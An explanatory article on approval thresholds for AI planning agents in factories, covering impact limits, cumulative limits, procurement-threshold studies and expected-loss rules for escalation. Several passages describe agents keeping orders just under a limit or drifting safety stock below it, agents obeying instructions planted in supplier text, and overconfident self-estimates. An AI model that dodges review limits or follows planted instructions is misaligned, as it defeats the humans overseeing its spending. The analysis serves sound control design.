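# Human sign-off thresholds for autonomous planning and supply-chain agents in factories

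## What a validation threshold is

A validation threshold is a rule that stops a software agent from executing an action until a person has approved it. Factories need such rules because they have begun to let software order parts, move stock between warehouses, reschedule production and reroute shipments, which planners and buyers used to do themselves. This software, called a planning agent, is usually built on a language model and chooses and executes planning or supply-chain actions without step-by-step instruction. SAP, a German company whose software keeps many manufacturers' purchasing and production records, is releasing assistants for planning, manufacturing and logistics in stages through 2026. According to Food Logistics' *SAP’s New Joule Agents Automate Key Supply Chain Management Tasks*, one SAP agent validates production orders and releases them by itself when they are ready.

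These agents work in a cycle, which *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes in general terms. The agent takes in the current state, retrieves whatever else it needs, makes a plan, acts through another program, observes the result and starts again. The threshold applies after the agent makes a plan and before it acts.

### One purchase order, from shortage to execution

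In an invented example, a pump plant uses 300 bearings a day and has 2,400 in stock, enough for eight working days. A delivery due on day five slips to the end of day fifteen. The planning agent compares the stock, the production schedule and the open deliveries, and finds that the line will be 2,100 bearings short. So far the agent has only read data, so there is no action for a person to stop.

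The agent next compares three options: faster freight from the usual supplier, borrowing bearings from a sister plant, or buying them from a second supplier the company has already approved. It chooses to buy 2,100 bearings from the second supplier at $14 each, or $29,400 in total. It writes a requisition, an internal request that names the material, quantity, delivery date, supplier and budget to be charged. Business software turns the requisition into a purchase order, which the agent sends to the supplier. The agent then reads the supplier's confirmation and updates the production schedule.

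Now suppose the plant wants a person to review any purchase above $20,000. The bearing order exceeds that threshold, so the software holds the requisition and forwards it to a buyer with the agent's reasons. Sending a proposed action to a person because it crossed a threshold is called escalation. The buyer can approve the order, refuse it, or cut the quantity. A person's approval of a specific action before the agent executes it is called sign-off. If the plant had been short only 700 bearings, the order would have come to $9,800 and the agent would have placed it without human review.

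The software can hold the order at two points, as a requisition or as a finished purchase order. Up to Release 2.2, SAP's approval procedure covered only requisitions. Release 3.0 extended it to purchase orders, contracts and other purchasing documents. In SAP's *Release Procedure*, an approver can release a requisition item by item but a purchase order only as a whole, so one doubtful item holds up everything else on the purchase order. A threshold no longer helps once the order has gone to the supplier, because the supplier may have started work and the buyer would have to negotiate a cancellation.

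The $20,000 rule is an impact limit, a threshold on the money or other loss an action puts at stake. A plant can also stop the agent when a probability passes a cut-off, or when the action or situation is too unlike those already handled (a precedent trigger). It can also reserve some decisions for people, regardless of their size or probability.

### What a threshold is not

An access permission determines whether the agent can take an action at all. If its account has no right to change a supplier's bank details, the attempt fails and nobody is asked to approve it. A threshold applies to actions the agent has the right to take, and determines which of them need a person's approval first. The two are easy to mix up because companies often keep them in the same place. For example, Zhou and colleagues describe project settings that list both the tools an agent may use and the commands that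 need approval.

In a recommendation system, every action waits for a person. Supply Chain Management Review's *From human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop* (2026) describes a case from a consumer goods maker. Five days into the month, a monitoring agent detected that orders in the company's East region were running more than 5% above plan. Other agents raised the forecast, projected a stockout within 14 days and a fall in service levels from 96% to just over 80%, and found spare stock at a central warehouse. They recommended moving 1,000 units east, but planners kept responsibility for approving and executing the transfer. An agent working under a threshold could have made the transfer without approval if it fell within the agent's limits. When the planner is away for an afternoon, a recommendation system executes nothing, while an agent under a threshold continues to execute actions within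 its limits.

In review after the fact, a person examines an action after the agent has taken it. Zhou and colleagues distinguish this from approval before execution and from escalation triggers, under which an agent runs freely until it meets a warning sign such as an irreversible operation or low confidence. Later review may well be enough for a transfer between a company's own warehouses, which a lorry can reverse the next day. It would come too late to save the money spent on the bearings, though it might improve the next order.

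An automatic safety shutdown stops a machine without waiting for a person, whereas a validation threshold holds an action until a person responds. For example, a light curtain stops a press when a hand breaks the beam, and it would be useless if it waited for approval. If nobody responds, a stopped press is usually safe to leave, but a held purchase order can do harm because the pump line still runs out of bearings after day eight.

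### From the exception principle to approval limits

The idea that managers should see only the unusual cases is older than computing. In *Shop Management* (1903), the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor described the head of a large firm overwhelmed by "an ocean of letters and reports", initialling each one in the belief that this kept him in touch. Under what Taylor called the exception principle, an assistant would first go through condensed reports and point out departures from past averages or from the standard, both the especially good and the bad. The manager would then spend his time on those exceptions and on wider policy. The principle determines which reports a manager sees but does not hold work back for his approval, so by itself it is a form of review after the fact.

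Rules that hold work back developed around spending. *Management Accounting in an Early Integrated Industrial* (Johnson, 1975) studies the Du Pont powder company from 1903 to 1912. Anyone there who proposed new plant or equipment had to fill in a standard form with the expected cost, the expected savings and evidence of proper authorization. After the money was spent, a further report compared the actual cost with the estimate.

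The modern descendant is the delegation-of-authority table, which lists how much money each rank in a company may commit. Carbon Revolution, which makes carbon-fibre wheels, has a fairly typical one in its *Authority Levels and Delegation Policy* (2021). For raw materials and other direct production costs, a supervisor can authorise up to $20,000 and a plant manager up to $350,000. The plant manager's limit rises to $500,000 for repeat purchases under an existing blanket order, which is a standing order for a listed material at a negotiated price. It drops to $20,000 for expenses outside production, such as marketing or IT. The table therefore gives managers more room to repeat what the company has done before. The policy also forbids staff to split a transaction to get under a limit, and the person who authorises a purchase order cannot be the person who created it.

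Every such table balances the cost of checking against the risk of not checking. *Decentralization of the Capital Budgeting Authority*, a paper in *Management Science*, presents an early formal model of this trade-off. In the model, two limits sort investment proposals into those a division may approve alone, those it may reject alone and those it must send to headquarters.

Business software then took over the routing. SAP's stated aim was to replace written signatures with electronic ones while keeping dual control, the rule that a second person must agree. In the example accompanying SAP's *Release Procedure w/o Classification (Pur. Reqs.)*, a requisition item worth more than $10,000 needs approval from a project manager, a department manager, a cost-centre manager and a controller before it reaches the chief executive. Microsoft's Business Central software gives smaller companies a simpler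 version. Its guide *Set Up Approval Users* describes a "Purchase Amount Approval Limit" field that an administrator fills in for each user.

### When the party under the limit is an agent

All of these limits assume an employee on the other side, and much of the protection comes from that assumption.

The most obvious change is speed. Gieger and Metzger (2026) write in *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience* that the time between detecting a disruption and acting on it can now be minutes instead of days. (Metzger is an executive at SAP, which sells such agents.) The slower process included checks that nobody designed. If a buyer was about to order from the wrong supplier, a colleague had a day or two to mention it. When the process takes minutes, the only checks left are the ones somebody has written down.

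A limit on each order also loosely caps total spending when a person places the orders, because a person can place only so many in a day. An agent that places fifty orders of $19,000 in a morning has committed $950,000 without crossing a $20,000 limit. Companies have long known that employees can split purchases to stay under a limit. The *Signature Authorization and Delegation of Authority Policy* (2025) of Optimas, a distributor of industrial fasteners, counts a series of reasonably related transactions as one, and an employee who divides a purchase to evade a limit faces discipline up to dismissal. An agent can produce the same pattern without intending to evade the limit, because small, frequent orders keep stocks low, and the threat of dismissal does nothing to prevent this.

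The hardest change concerns actions that nobody listed in advance. No authority table covers everything, so Optimas relies on people's judgment for the rest. Its policy requires signatories to use "common sense and judgment", to pass unusual contracts to a higher level even when the sum is within their own authority, and to send novel or higher-risk matters to the chief executive regardless of value. An agent with access to purchasing, scheduling and freight systems can combine them in ways that the table's author did not foresee. A language model can often apply an instruction like Optimas' sensibly, but the company is relying on the same model that proposed an action to flag it as unusual, which is a weak check. The alternative is to define "unusual" in terms that separate software can measure.

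Approval software can also fail in ways that did not matter much before plants used agents. Microsoft's software automatically approves a user's requests if that user is both a requester and an approver in the same workflow group. A plant that ran its agent under the login of a buyer with both roles would remove the check on the agent's orders, probably without noticing.

### The triggers in a work of fiction

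Wouter Beneke's 2025 short story *Tomorrow's Industry Today* follows an operations manager at an imaginary aerospace manufacturer through a single working day in 2030 with several triggers. Beneke works for XMPro, which sells software for running and governing industrial AI agents. As fiction, the story isn't evidence, but it makes the mechanics easy to see.

In the story, a supply-chain agent reports a 72% chance that a titanium shipment from Malaysia will be late. Because this is above the company's 65% cut-off for critical materials, the agent waits for staff to choose among its three proposals. They pick a domestic supplier at a 12% premium, after the finance controller notices that the agent's cost model left out the value of the customer contracts at risk. An earlier briefing puts the likelihood of delay at 68 to 84%, which is also entirely above the cut-off. The 72% is an event probability,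 meaning the chance that something happens in the world, and doesn't measure whether buying from the domestic supplier is a good idea.

The second case concerns the agent's own reliability. Another agent has invented a manufacturing process for a customer's prototype and tested it in more than 15,000 simulations, but no factory has ever run it. The agent's confidence that the part will last is 87.3%, below the 95% the company requires for aerospace components. The error probability, the chance that the agent's proposal is wrong, is therefore 12.7%, and the company allows at most 5%. The process would also involve reconfiguring equipment beyond what agents may approve alone. This is roughly the closest the story comes to an impact limit, and Beneke gives no monetary figure for it.

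In the evening, a regional power failure hits the company's Malaysian plant. The control system pauses critical operations, classifies the situation as a "novel environment" and produces three possible responses, but it may not execute any of them because there is too little precedent. Two executives disagree over which to choose. The more cautious one prevails, and events in the story later prove her right. Elsewhere in the story, a production line goes into a safety shutdown when its confidence that a batch of composite is faulty reaches 92%, above the limit of 90%, and restarting it requires sign-off.

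In the boardroom scene, the chief financial officer complains that the company had 342 human reviews last quarter, up 22% from the quarter before. Each took an average of 47 minutes and cost about $1,200, for a total of about 268 hours and $410,400, which she calls "nearly half a million dollars". She says competitors with fewer reviews claim 15% greater efficiency. The operations manager points to quality failures at rivals that loosened their controls, and the board agrees to relax the thresholds only for low-risk decisions.

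Neither side has the figures that would settle the argument. If each review costs $1,200 and one in a hundred stops a bad action, the reviews pay for themselves if the average bad action would have cost more than $120,000. The story doesn't include how many of the 342 proposals were wrong, or how many of the wrong ones the reviewers stopped. Some of the 342 must have been false escalations, which are sound actions sent to a person needlessly. The opposite failure is a missed escalation, in which the agent executes a harmful action because it crossed no threshold. A count of reviews would not include any missed escalations.

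## Financial impact limits

A financial impact limit sets an amount and a way to measure what an action puts at stake. Any action that measures above the amount must wait for human sign-off. The pump plant set the amount at $20,000 and measures each action by the price of the order. The measure deserves more thought than the amount, because an action measured at zero passes any limit.

### What to measure

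The simplest measure is transaction value, the sum that an action commits the company to pay. Software can read it straight off the requisition.

An action's worst plausible loss is what the company would lose if the action turned out badly, after cancelling, returning or reselling whatever it could. "Plausible" needs a definition because one can imagine a ruinous outcome for almost any order. Mohammadi (2026) uses a percentile in *The Irreversibility Budget*. If 95% of similar orders would lose at most $8,000, the order's worst plausible loss is $8,000.

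Total exposure is the running sum of prices or losses over many actions. Under a limit on total exposure, a small order can need sign-off because of the orders that came before it.

*Agentic AI Liability in Autonomous Supply Chain Decisions*, a note for manufacturers from the American law firm Foley & Lardner, describes four ways a supply-chain agent can go wrong. The table assigns them invented sums.

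| What the agent does | Price of each action | Worst plausible loss of each action | Total spending that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads duplicated demand data and places 12 unneeded orders | $15,000 | $7,500 | $180,000 |
| Cuts safety stock on the basis of outdated supplier data | $0 | $120,000 | $0 |
| Mistakes a data lag for a delay and books air freight for five shipments | $16,000 | $16,000 | $80,000 |
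| Re-routes a temperature-sensitive load through extreme temperatures | $900 | $250,000 | $900 |

With a $20,000 limit on price, the agent does all of this without asking anyone. A $20,000 limit on worst plausible loss stops the safety-stock cut and the re-routing but allows all the unneeded orders and air freight bookings. A $60,000 limit on the day's spending does the reverse. A $60,000 limit on the day's combined worst plausible losses stops the safety-stock cut, the re-routing, the ninth order and the fourth air freight booking.

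Requisitions do not state the worst plausible loss, so it has to be estimated. If the planning agent supplies the estimate, it in effect sets its own limit. In Mohammadi's design, separate software identifies the type of action from the system the agent calls and looks up the loss for that type. If it cannot identify the action, it uses the highest matching loss figure. Mohammadi tested the design in a simulation of a company's purchasing agents. When the software put losses at half their true level, the company exceeded its risk limit in 32% of runs. When it put them at four times the true level, the agents executed only 5% of the value they proposed. A plant would notice within a day that losses were overestimated, but it might not notice an underestimate until it had lost the money.

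Estimating losses correctly is worth some trouble, though. In a mix of refundable and final purchases, agents executed 1.8 times as much value under limits based on loss as under a cap on face value.

When manufacturers estimate potential losses, they should not assume that the agent's vendor will compensate them. Foley warns that standard contracts typically cap the vendor's liability at the fees paid, often a year's subscription, and exclude liability for consequences such as lost production. Foley also advises manufacturers to set escalation limits on quantities and routing changes as well as dollar values. This is sensible for a plant that cannot estimate the cost of a re-routing, since it can simply require a person to approve every re-routing of temperature-sensitive goods.

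### An agent that cuts safety stock

Safety stock is the extra stock a plant keeps in case deliveries come late or demand runs high. Suppose the pump plant's usual supplier delivers 1,500 bearings every five working days at $12 each, so each order costs $18,000. The plant's safety stock is 900 bearings, enough to last three days if a delivery is late. The agent, whose goal is to free up cash, finds old records in which this supplier always delivered on time. It lowers the safety stock to 300 bearings, enough for one day.

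The agent carries out the change by ordering 600 fewer bearings next time. The order falls from $18,000 to $10,800, further below the $20,000 limit. Total spending falls too, so a daily or monthly spending cap would not stop the change either. The plant frees $7,200 in cash and, if annual storage and financing costs are 20% of the stock's value, saves $1,440 a year.

Now suppose a stopped line costs the plant $60,000 a day. With b days of safety stock and a delivery D days late, the line stops for D − b days, or not at all if D is no larger than b. The cost of the agent's decision is the difference between the stoppage with one day of stock and the stoppage with three:

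| Delivery is late by | Line stops with 900 in reserve | Line stops with 300 in reserve | Extra loss from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0 days | 0 days | $0 |
| 2 days | 0 days | 1 day | $60,000 |
| 3 days | 0 days | 2 days | $120,000 |
| 10 days | 7 days | 9 days | $120,000 |

The extra loss stops growing at $120,000 because the missing bearings would have covered only two days. Penalties for missed deliveries and rush freight would add to this loss. It would take 83 years of savings to cover the loss from one delivery that came three days late. Whether the cut is worth making depends on how often deliveries are late, which an impact limit, unlike an expected-loss rule, does not take into account. But a $20,000 limit on worst plausible loss would still send the decision to a planner, who might know that the supplier has changed its haulier.

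A series of small changes can still get past that limit. If the agent lowers the safety stock by 100 bearings a week, each step removes a third of a day's cover and puts exactly $20,000 at risk. No step exceeds the limit, so after six weeks the safety stock is down to 300 without anyone having approved it. The plant can prevent this by measuring each change from the level a person last approved rather than from last week's level. The second step would then count as $40,000 and require sign-off.

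### Per order, per day, per supplier and per agent

The same arithmetic applies to the earlier example of fifty $19,000 orders. A limit of L on each order allows n orders to total as much as n × L, and it does not restrict n.

On August 1, 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital switched on faulty software that could not recognise when it had filled an order. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the software sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million. Knight had firm-wide capital thresholds, but according to Quimbee's case summary, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, it had not connected its risk monitor to order entry, so the orders continued after the total passed the threshold.

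Language-model agents have overspent in a similar way on a smaller scale. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) documents 63 incidents in which agents exceeded their computing budgets, for instance by repeating a failed step that cost a few cents each time. The incidents come from public reports, so they cannot show how common overruns are.

A daily spending limit indirectly restricts the number of orders, but its effect depends on when the day begins. If a $60,000 limit resets at midnight, the agent can commit $60,000 at 23:55 and another $60,000 ten minutes later. Applying the limit to spending over the past 24 hours prevents this. The agent could still spend $60,000 every working day, or $15 million over 250 days, so a plant also needs a limit over a longer period. In one of Mohammadi's tests, limits that reset after each period let through 72% of a series of purchases paced to fit them.

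A limit per supplier adds together orders that look unrelated in the daily figures, such as one large purchase split over several weeks. It also caps what the plant loses if that supplier goes bankrupt. However, an agent with a limit of $100,000 per supplier can still commit $1 million across ten suppliers.

*Global Coherence* (2026) proves that multiple agents cannot protect a shared budget if each checks only its own spending. With an unspent budget of 10, two agents can each pass their own check and spend 6, for a total of 12. To prevent this, a plant can either give each agent a fixed share of the budget or require every purchase to clear a central account. Fixed shares are simpler, but one agent cannot use what another leaves unspent. When an agent delegates work to a helper agent, the software in *Concordat* (2026) deducts the helper's allowance from the first agent's, so the two cannot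 spend the same money. An early version accepted negative allowances, which let an agent increase its own budget by delegating.

A central account also has to check the balance and reserve the money in a single step. Otherwise, two agents can read the same balance and both spend it. Khan reproduced this fault, and the agents exceeded their budget in all 30 trials. They never exceeded it when they used a counter that only one agent could use at a time.

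In Mohammadi's main simulation, fifty purchasing agents could each place orders of up to $50,000, and the company would tolerate up to $250,000 of exposure in a trading day, measured as loss after recovery. A price alert made all the agents more likely to buy at once. With limits only on individual orders and on each agent's rate of ordering, the company exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. It stayed within its tolerance with ten agents but exceeded it by a factor of 48 with a thousand. A central account kept the company within its tolerance in every run.

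Once the price alert had used up the account's allowance for the day, routine purchases had to wait until it reset. Letting a person approve up to 50 further purchases restored 93% of the later activity and added $75,000 of human-approved exposure. The account also treated losses as independent, but if all fifty agents overbuy the same metal, its resale price may fall for all of them. When Mohammadi cut the average recovery from 75% to 25% during the rush, the company exceeded its tolerance in 59% of runs, even though the account still showed it as safe.

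Little has been published on how to choose the number. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) proposes escalation thresholds by amount and level of risk but leaves the values to future work. In the simulation, setting the account at half the company's tolerance preserved 93% of routine purchases before the rush, while setting it at twice the tolerance led to overruns in 33% of runs. Those percentages depend on the invented company, but a plant could run the same simulation on its own order history.

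### How officials respond to a monetary threshold

Monetary thresholds also change the behaviour of the people who work under them. The best evidence comes from public procurement, where the law sets the thresholds and governments record the contracts.

A Czech reform in July 2006 provided something close to an experiment. Until then, public bodies had to award contracts through auctions open to any qualified firm. The reform let officials instead invite at least five firms of their own choosing if the contract's expected cost was at or below a threshold, which was 20 million koruna (about $1 million) for construction. The officials estimated the cost themselves. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, compared contract values before and after the reform, using more than 45,000 contracts from 2005 to 2010. They needed the earlier years for comparison because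 officials like round numbers, so contracts clustered at whole millions even before the threshold existed.

After the reform, contracts bunched just below the threshold. Palguta (2016) reports that contracts in the last 250,000 koruna below it increased by 156% for construction, 113% for goods and 182% for services. The bunching stayed at the legal figure from year to year instead of rising with construction prices, so a change in what public bodies needed probably doesn't explain it. Palguta and Pertold estimate that officials manipulated about 11% of the contracts they awarded under the new procedure.

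After the reform, anonymously owned firms also became about three times as likely to win construction contracts just below the threshold. Czech law allowed these firms to issue shares that belonged to whoever held them, with no register of owners. Relative to the official estimate, their prices on these contracts were 8.9 percentage points higher than those of firms with traceable owners. Palguta and Pertold found neither effect for goods. They had no data on the quality of the work, so some of the higher price may reflect better work.

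Later studies confirm the bunching in many countries but differ on the harm. When the Czech thresholds changed in 2012 and 2016, the bunching moved to the new figures, and Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus (2025) found that reducing officials' discretion lowered prices. Szucs (2024), in *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement*, found that discretion in Hungary raised prices and favoured less productive firms. Across the European Union, Tas (2019), in *Bunching below thresholds to manipulate public procurement*, identified 10–13% of the authorities examined as probable manipulators, and these authorities' contracts below the threshold cost 18–28% more.

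In the United States, by contrast, *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement* (Carril, 2019) found that the contracts under more scrutiny performed worse afterwards, and that the extra rules discouraged some purchases altogether. In Italian public works, *Procurement with Manipulation* (Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues) found bunching in administrations led by appointed officials but not in those led by elected ones. The harm seems to depend on why the buyer avoids the procedure and on whether the procedure worked well, so a factory whose reviewers rarely stop a bad order loses little when an order bypasses review.

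How the buyer gets below the threshold also matters. *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement* (Ivars and Olave Cruz, 2025) distinguishes shifting, which lowers the value of one contract, from splitting, which divides it into several. The study covers Colombia, where buyers must hold some form of auction on either side of each threshold. At the lower threshold, buyers mostly shifted, with almost no harm to the outcome and a lower final price.

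For a factory, shifting can be worse than splitting. An agent avoiding the $20,000 limit could split the pump plant's order for 2,100 bearings into two orders of $14,700, and the plant would receive all the bearings it needed. If the agent instead shifted to a single order of 1,428 bearings for $19,992, the plant would be 672 bearings short and lose more than two days of production, or about $134,000.

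### Whether totals and audits stop splitting

The obvious remedy for splitting is to apply the limit to the combined value of the pieces, and Spain tried this. Spanish officials could award small goods and services contracts directly only if they were worth less than €15,000. *The invasion of minor contracts* (2020), an investigation by the Spanish non-profit newsroom Civio, found that almost 10% of the small contracts it examined in these categories were priced between €14,900 and €14,999.99. Before March 2018, the limit was €18,000, and the yearly contract for running the fountains at one royal site cost €17,999.99. The price of that contract later fell to €14,900.

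By then the law also had a cumulative limit: a public body could not give the same company several small contracts that together exceeded the threshold. According to Civio's *Thousands of public contracts fail to comply with the law* (2020), more than 6,500 contracts, over 5% of those published, broke this rule on its strictest reading in the first seven months of 2019. In December 2018 an air base in Albacete signed 13 supply contracts with one company on a single day, worth €83,000 in total. The law relied on the body awarding a contract to check that the contract complied. Spain's experience, much like Knight's disconnected monitor, is therefore evidence against cumulative limits that nobody enforces. It tells us little about limits that software applies before each purchase. The main support for those is Mohammadi's simulation.

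The evidence for audits is older. Palguta cites Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003), who found that outside controls, together with less discretion for officials, reduced corruption in the purchase of medical goods in Argentina. But Palguta also cites Bandiera, Prat and Valletti (2009), who argue that heavy controls can do damage where officials waste money without profiting from it. An agent that places wasteful orders would usually not profit from them either.

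### From officials to agents

None of these procurement studies covers software agents, so applying them to a factory takes some judgment. Officials bunch contracts just below a threshold when they know it, can influence the contract value and gain by staying under it. The same conditions can apply to an agent that is not trying to deceive anyone. Its instructions may include the limit, it chooses the quantities, and a plant that scores it on speed rewards it for keeping orders just below the limit, at $19,900 for example.

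The Czech findings on who won the contracts apply less well to agents, because agents have no friends to favour. A dishonest supplier might still influence an agent through text in a quotation or an email. Mohammadi examined public test records in which agents working on different tasks encountered the same planted instruction. On average, 84% of them took the same outside action.

Agents are easier to check than officials because the plant can record every order they propose and change the limit at any time. If orders cluster just below $20,000, the plant can lower the limit to $15,000 for a month. Orders that the agent sized to fit the limit will change, while those that cost $19,900 because of how many bearings come in a box will not. The plant can also leave the limit out of the agent's instructions and have separate software apply it, although an agent that remembers which orders needed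 approval may still work out roughly where the limit is.

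## Probability cut-offs

A probability cut-off, such as a 5% chance that an order is wrong, can separate actions that an impact limit treats alike. The pump plant's agent might propose two orders that each put $60,000 at stake, one almost certainly right and the other little better than a guess. A $20,000 limit on losses would hold both for a buyer's approval, while the 5% cut-off would hold only the second.

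People use "risk" for two probabilities that need different treatment: event probability, such as the chance that a shipment will be late, and error probability, the chance that the agent has chosen badly.

### Late shipments and wrong orders

Suppose there is a 70% chance that the bearings will arrive a day too late, which would stop the line and cost $60,000. Faster freight would prevent this for $2,000. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.7 × $60,000 = $42,000, so the agent should pay for the freight. The same is true at any probability above 3.3% ($2,000 ÷ $60,000), so the forecast can be badly wrong without changing the right action. A planner who knew for certain whether the delivery would be late could save the $2,000 in the 30% of cases where it was on time, which is worth $600 on average. A review that costs $1,200, as in Beneke's story, would therefore lose money here.

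Now suppose the supplier has confirmed the delay, so the event is certain, and the agent proposes a substitute bearing from another maker. There is a 5% chance that the substitute cannot take the pump's load, which would force the plant to recall pumps at a cost of $400,000. The expected loss is $20,000, and an engineer could check the bearing's data sheet in an hour, so a 5% error probability justifies a stop here even though a 70% event probability did not in the earlier case.

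The imaginary company in Beneke's story applied its 65% cut-off to the probability of an event. That works as an alarm, but it is a poor guide to when an agent needs approval. Suppose the only remedy for a late delivery is a second supplier who charges $25,000 extra. Buying from that supplier is worthwhile if the chance of the $60,000 stoppage is above 42%. At 40%, waiting has an expected cost of $24,000, against $25,000 for buying. A phone call that established whether the delivery would be late would cut the expected cost to $10,000, saving $14,000. A 65% cut-off would not send the planner this case, but it would send one at 90%, where the same call would save only $2,500.

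### When a review pays for itself

Let p be the probability that the agent's action is wrong, and L the loss if the agent executes a wrong action. Without review, the expected loss is pL.

A review costs c, which includes the reviewer's time and the cost of the delay. The reviewer stops a wrong action with probability d, the catch rate, so a wrong action still gets through with probability p(1 − d). The reviewer also blocks a sound action with probability f, and the plant then loses the benefit B that the action would have brought. The expected cost with a review is therefore:

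c + p(1 − d)L + (1 − p)fB

The plant should escalate when this is less than pL. Moving the terms that contain p to one side gives the expected-loss rule:

escalate when p > (c + fB) / (dL + fB)

Suppose a review costs $1,200, a wrong action costs $60,000, and reviewers catch 80% of wrong actions. They also block 5% of sound actions, losing $10,000 each time. Review then lowers the expected cost when the probability of a wrong action is above $1,700 ÷ $48,500, or about 3.5%. An order with a 5% chance of being wrong has an expected cost of $3,000 without a review and $2,275 with one.

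If reviewers catch only 30% of wrong actions, the cut-off rises to $1,700 ÷ $18,500, or about 9.2%. Reviewing the same order then raises its expected cost from $3,000 to $3,775. Under this rule, a plant that distrusts its reviewers should send them less work. Both catch rates are assumptions, and a plant would have to measure its own.

With the other figures unchanged, the cut-off varies with the loss as follows:

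| Loss if the action is wrong | Cut-off if reviewers catch 80% | Cut-off if reviewers catch 30% |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 37.8% | 85.0% |
| $20,000 | 10.3% | 26.2% |
| $60,000 | 3.5% | 9.2% |
| $250,000 | 0.8% | 2.3% |

An impact limit is the same rule with p held fixed. Solving for the loss instead of the probability gives:

escalate when L > (c + (1 − p)fB) / (pd)

At the 80% catch rate, a $20,000 limit on losses is right for an agent that errs in about 10.3% of its actions. For an agent that errs in 1% of them, the limit should be about $212,000. A plant that sets a limit without considering error rates is still assuming a rate, and assuming that it is the same for every action under the limit. That is unlikely if the agent both repeats standing orders and chooses substitute parts. Carbon Revolution's higher limit for repeat purchases therefore makes sense.

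The error probability at which a review is worthwhile also changes during the day. In the *Queue & AI* (2026) model, it rises as the queue gets longer, because the reviewer's time becomes more valuable.

### Chow's rule and learning to defer

The expected-loss rule comes from pattern recognition. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow described the best rule for deciding when a recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, give the version based on costs, in which the system should reject an input when the expected loss from its best answer exceeds the cost of rejecting. If every error costs L and every rejection costs c, it should reject when the probability of error, p, exceeds c/L. This is the expected-loss rule with a perfect reviewer, who catches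 every wrong action and never blocks a sound one. For the $60,000 action, the cut-off would be 2%.

Franc and colleagues also prove that a system can use a rule of this form without a set penalty for rejection. It can fix the share of cases it will decide itself and minimise the expected loss on those, or fix the tolerable loss and decide as many cases as possible. A plant that cannot set such a penalty could therefore start from the number of requests its buyers have time for, and send them the actions with the highest expected loss.

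Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every case handed over, but people are better at some cases than others. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduces a more general approach called "learning to defer". In its example, a model is bad at recognising one type of melanoma but should still make the prediction if the doctor is even worse at it. In a factory, a buyer may be a good judge of suppliers and a poor judge of a schedule with 400 interlocking jobs, so the same error probability could justify a review of a purchase but not of a schedule change. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows that when all errors are equally bad and asking the expert carries no penalty, the best policy is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. The paper's method learns this policy from samples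 of the expert's past decisions, so a plant would need a record of what its buyers decided as well as what its agent proposed.

These models often assume that the person takes over the decision. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) assumes that a reviewed field on a document still has a fixed chance r of being wrong, so the rule becomes p > r + c/L. With a 1% chance of error after review, the cut-off for a $60,000 loss would be 3%. This version suits a buyer who works out the order from scratch. If the buyer only approves or refuses the agent's order, the version with a catch rate is a better fit, because more errors will get past the buyer when the agent makes more of them.

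The loss can also depend on the direction of the error. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, studied a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. In their illustrative example, the loss from a missed warm day equals that of 100 reviews, and the loss from a false alarm equals that of three. With a perfect reviewer, the cut-off is a 1% chance of error when the model predicts a safe day and 33% when it predicts a warm one. Similarly, a factory loses more by failing to order bearings it needs than by ordering bearings it doesn't. But when an agent decides not to order, it proposes no action, so a plant that checks only proposed actions never applies the stricter cut-off.

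### How well agents predict their own errors

All of these rules require the plant to estimate p. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) shows how easily a formula can produce a number without evidence. Srivastava and Sah calculate expected loss by multiplying the chance of a failure, the chance that it takes effect and the size of the loss. They apply this to Knight Capital's 45 minutes of faulty trading, which lost $440 million. Assuming an exposure of $500 million and a 0.9 chance of taking effect, they calculate a failure probability of 98%, but a single accident is not enough to estimate how often Knight's software releases failed.

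The easiest way to get a probability is to have the agent attach a confidence figure to each proposal. Whether a plant can use that figure depends partly on calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If a well-calibrated agent gives each of 100 orders a 5% chance of error, about five will be wrong. Researchers usually measure calibration by grouping predictions by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and success rate across the groups. The result is called the expected calibration error, and a value of zero is perfect.

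A cut-off needs discrimination as well as calibration, meaning that the agent must give higher error probabilities to the actions that are in fact wrong. An agent that errs in 5% of its orders and gives every order a 5% chance of error is perfectly calibrated, but a buyer cannot use its figures to choose which orders to check. The probabilities need little precision far from the cut-off because, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, Chow's rule requires only knowing which side of the cut-off the probability is on. If the cut-off is 3.5%, confusing 20% with 40% does not change whether an action needs sign-off, but confusing 2% with 5% does.

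Recent tests have found problems with both calibration and discrimination. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models of the time 100 difficult software-repair tasks. Another copy of the same model then examined each finished repair and estimated the chance that it worked. The average estimate was 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex, which succeeded on 35% of tasks; 77% for Gemini 3 Pro, which succeeded on 22%; and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5, which succeeded on 27%.

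How much harm this does depends on the cut-off. GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate implies a 27% chance of error, which is too low but still far above a 3.5% cut-off, so a plant would probably review most of its work. Gemini's estimates of success before starting a task averaged 99%, so most of its work would pass without review, although nearly four in five of its repairs failed.

A simple statistical correction, fitted to past results, can bring a model's average estimate in line with its actual success rate. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But when Kaddour and colleagues compared successful repairs with failed ones, the successful one had the higher estimate only 58% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and the correction could not improve that. Asking the checking copy to look for faults helped more with the other two models. For one repair that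 failed, an ordinary check estimated an 85% chance of success, while the fault-finding check found that another part of the program would drop the new data and estimated 25%.

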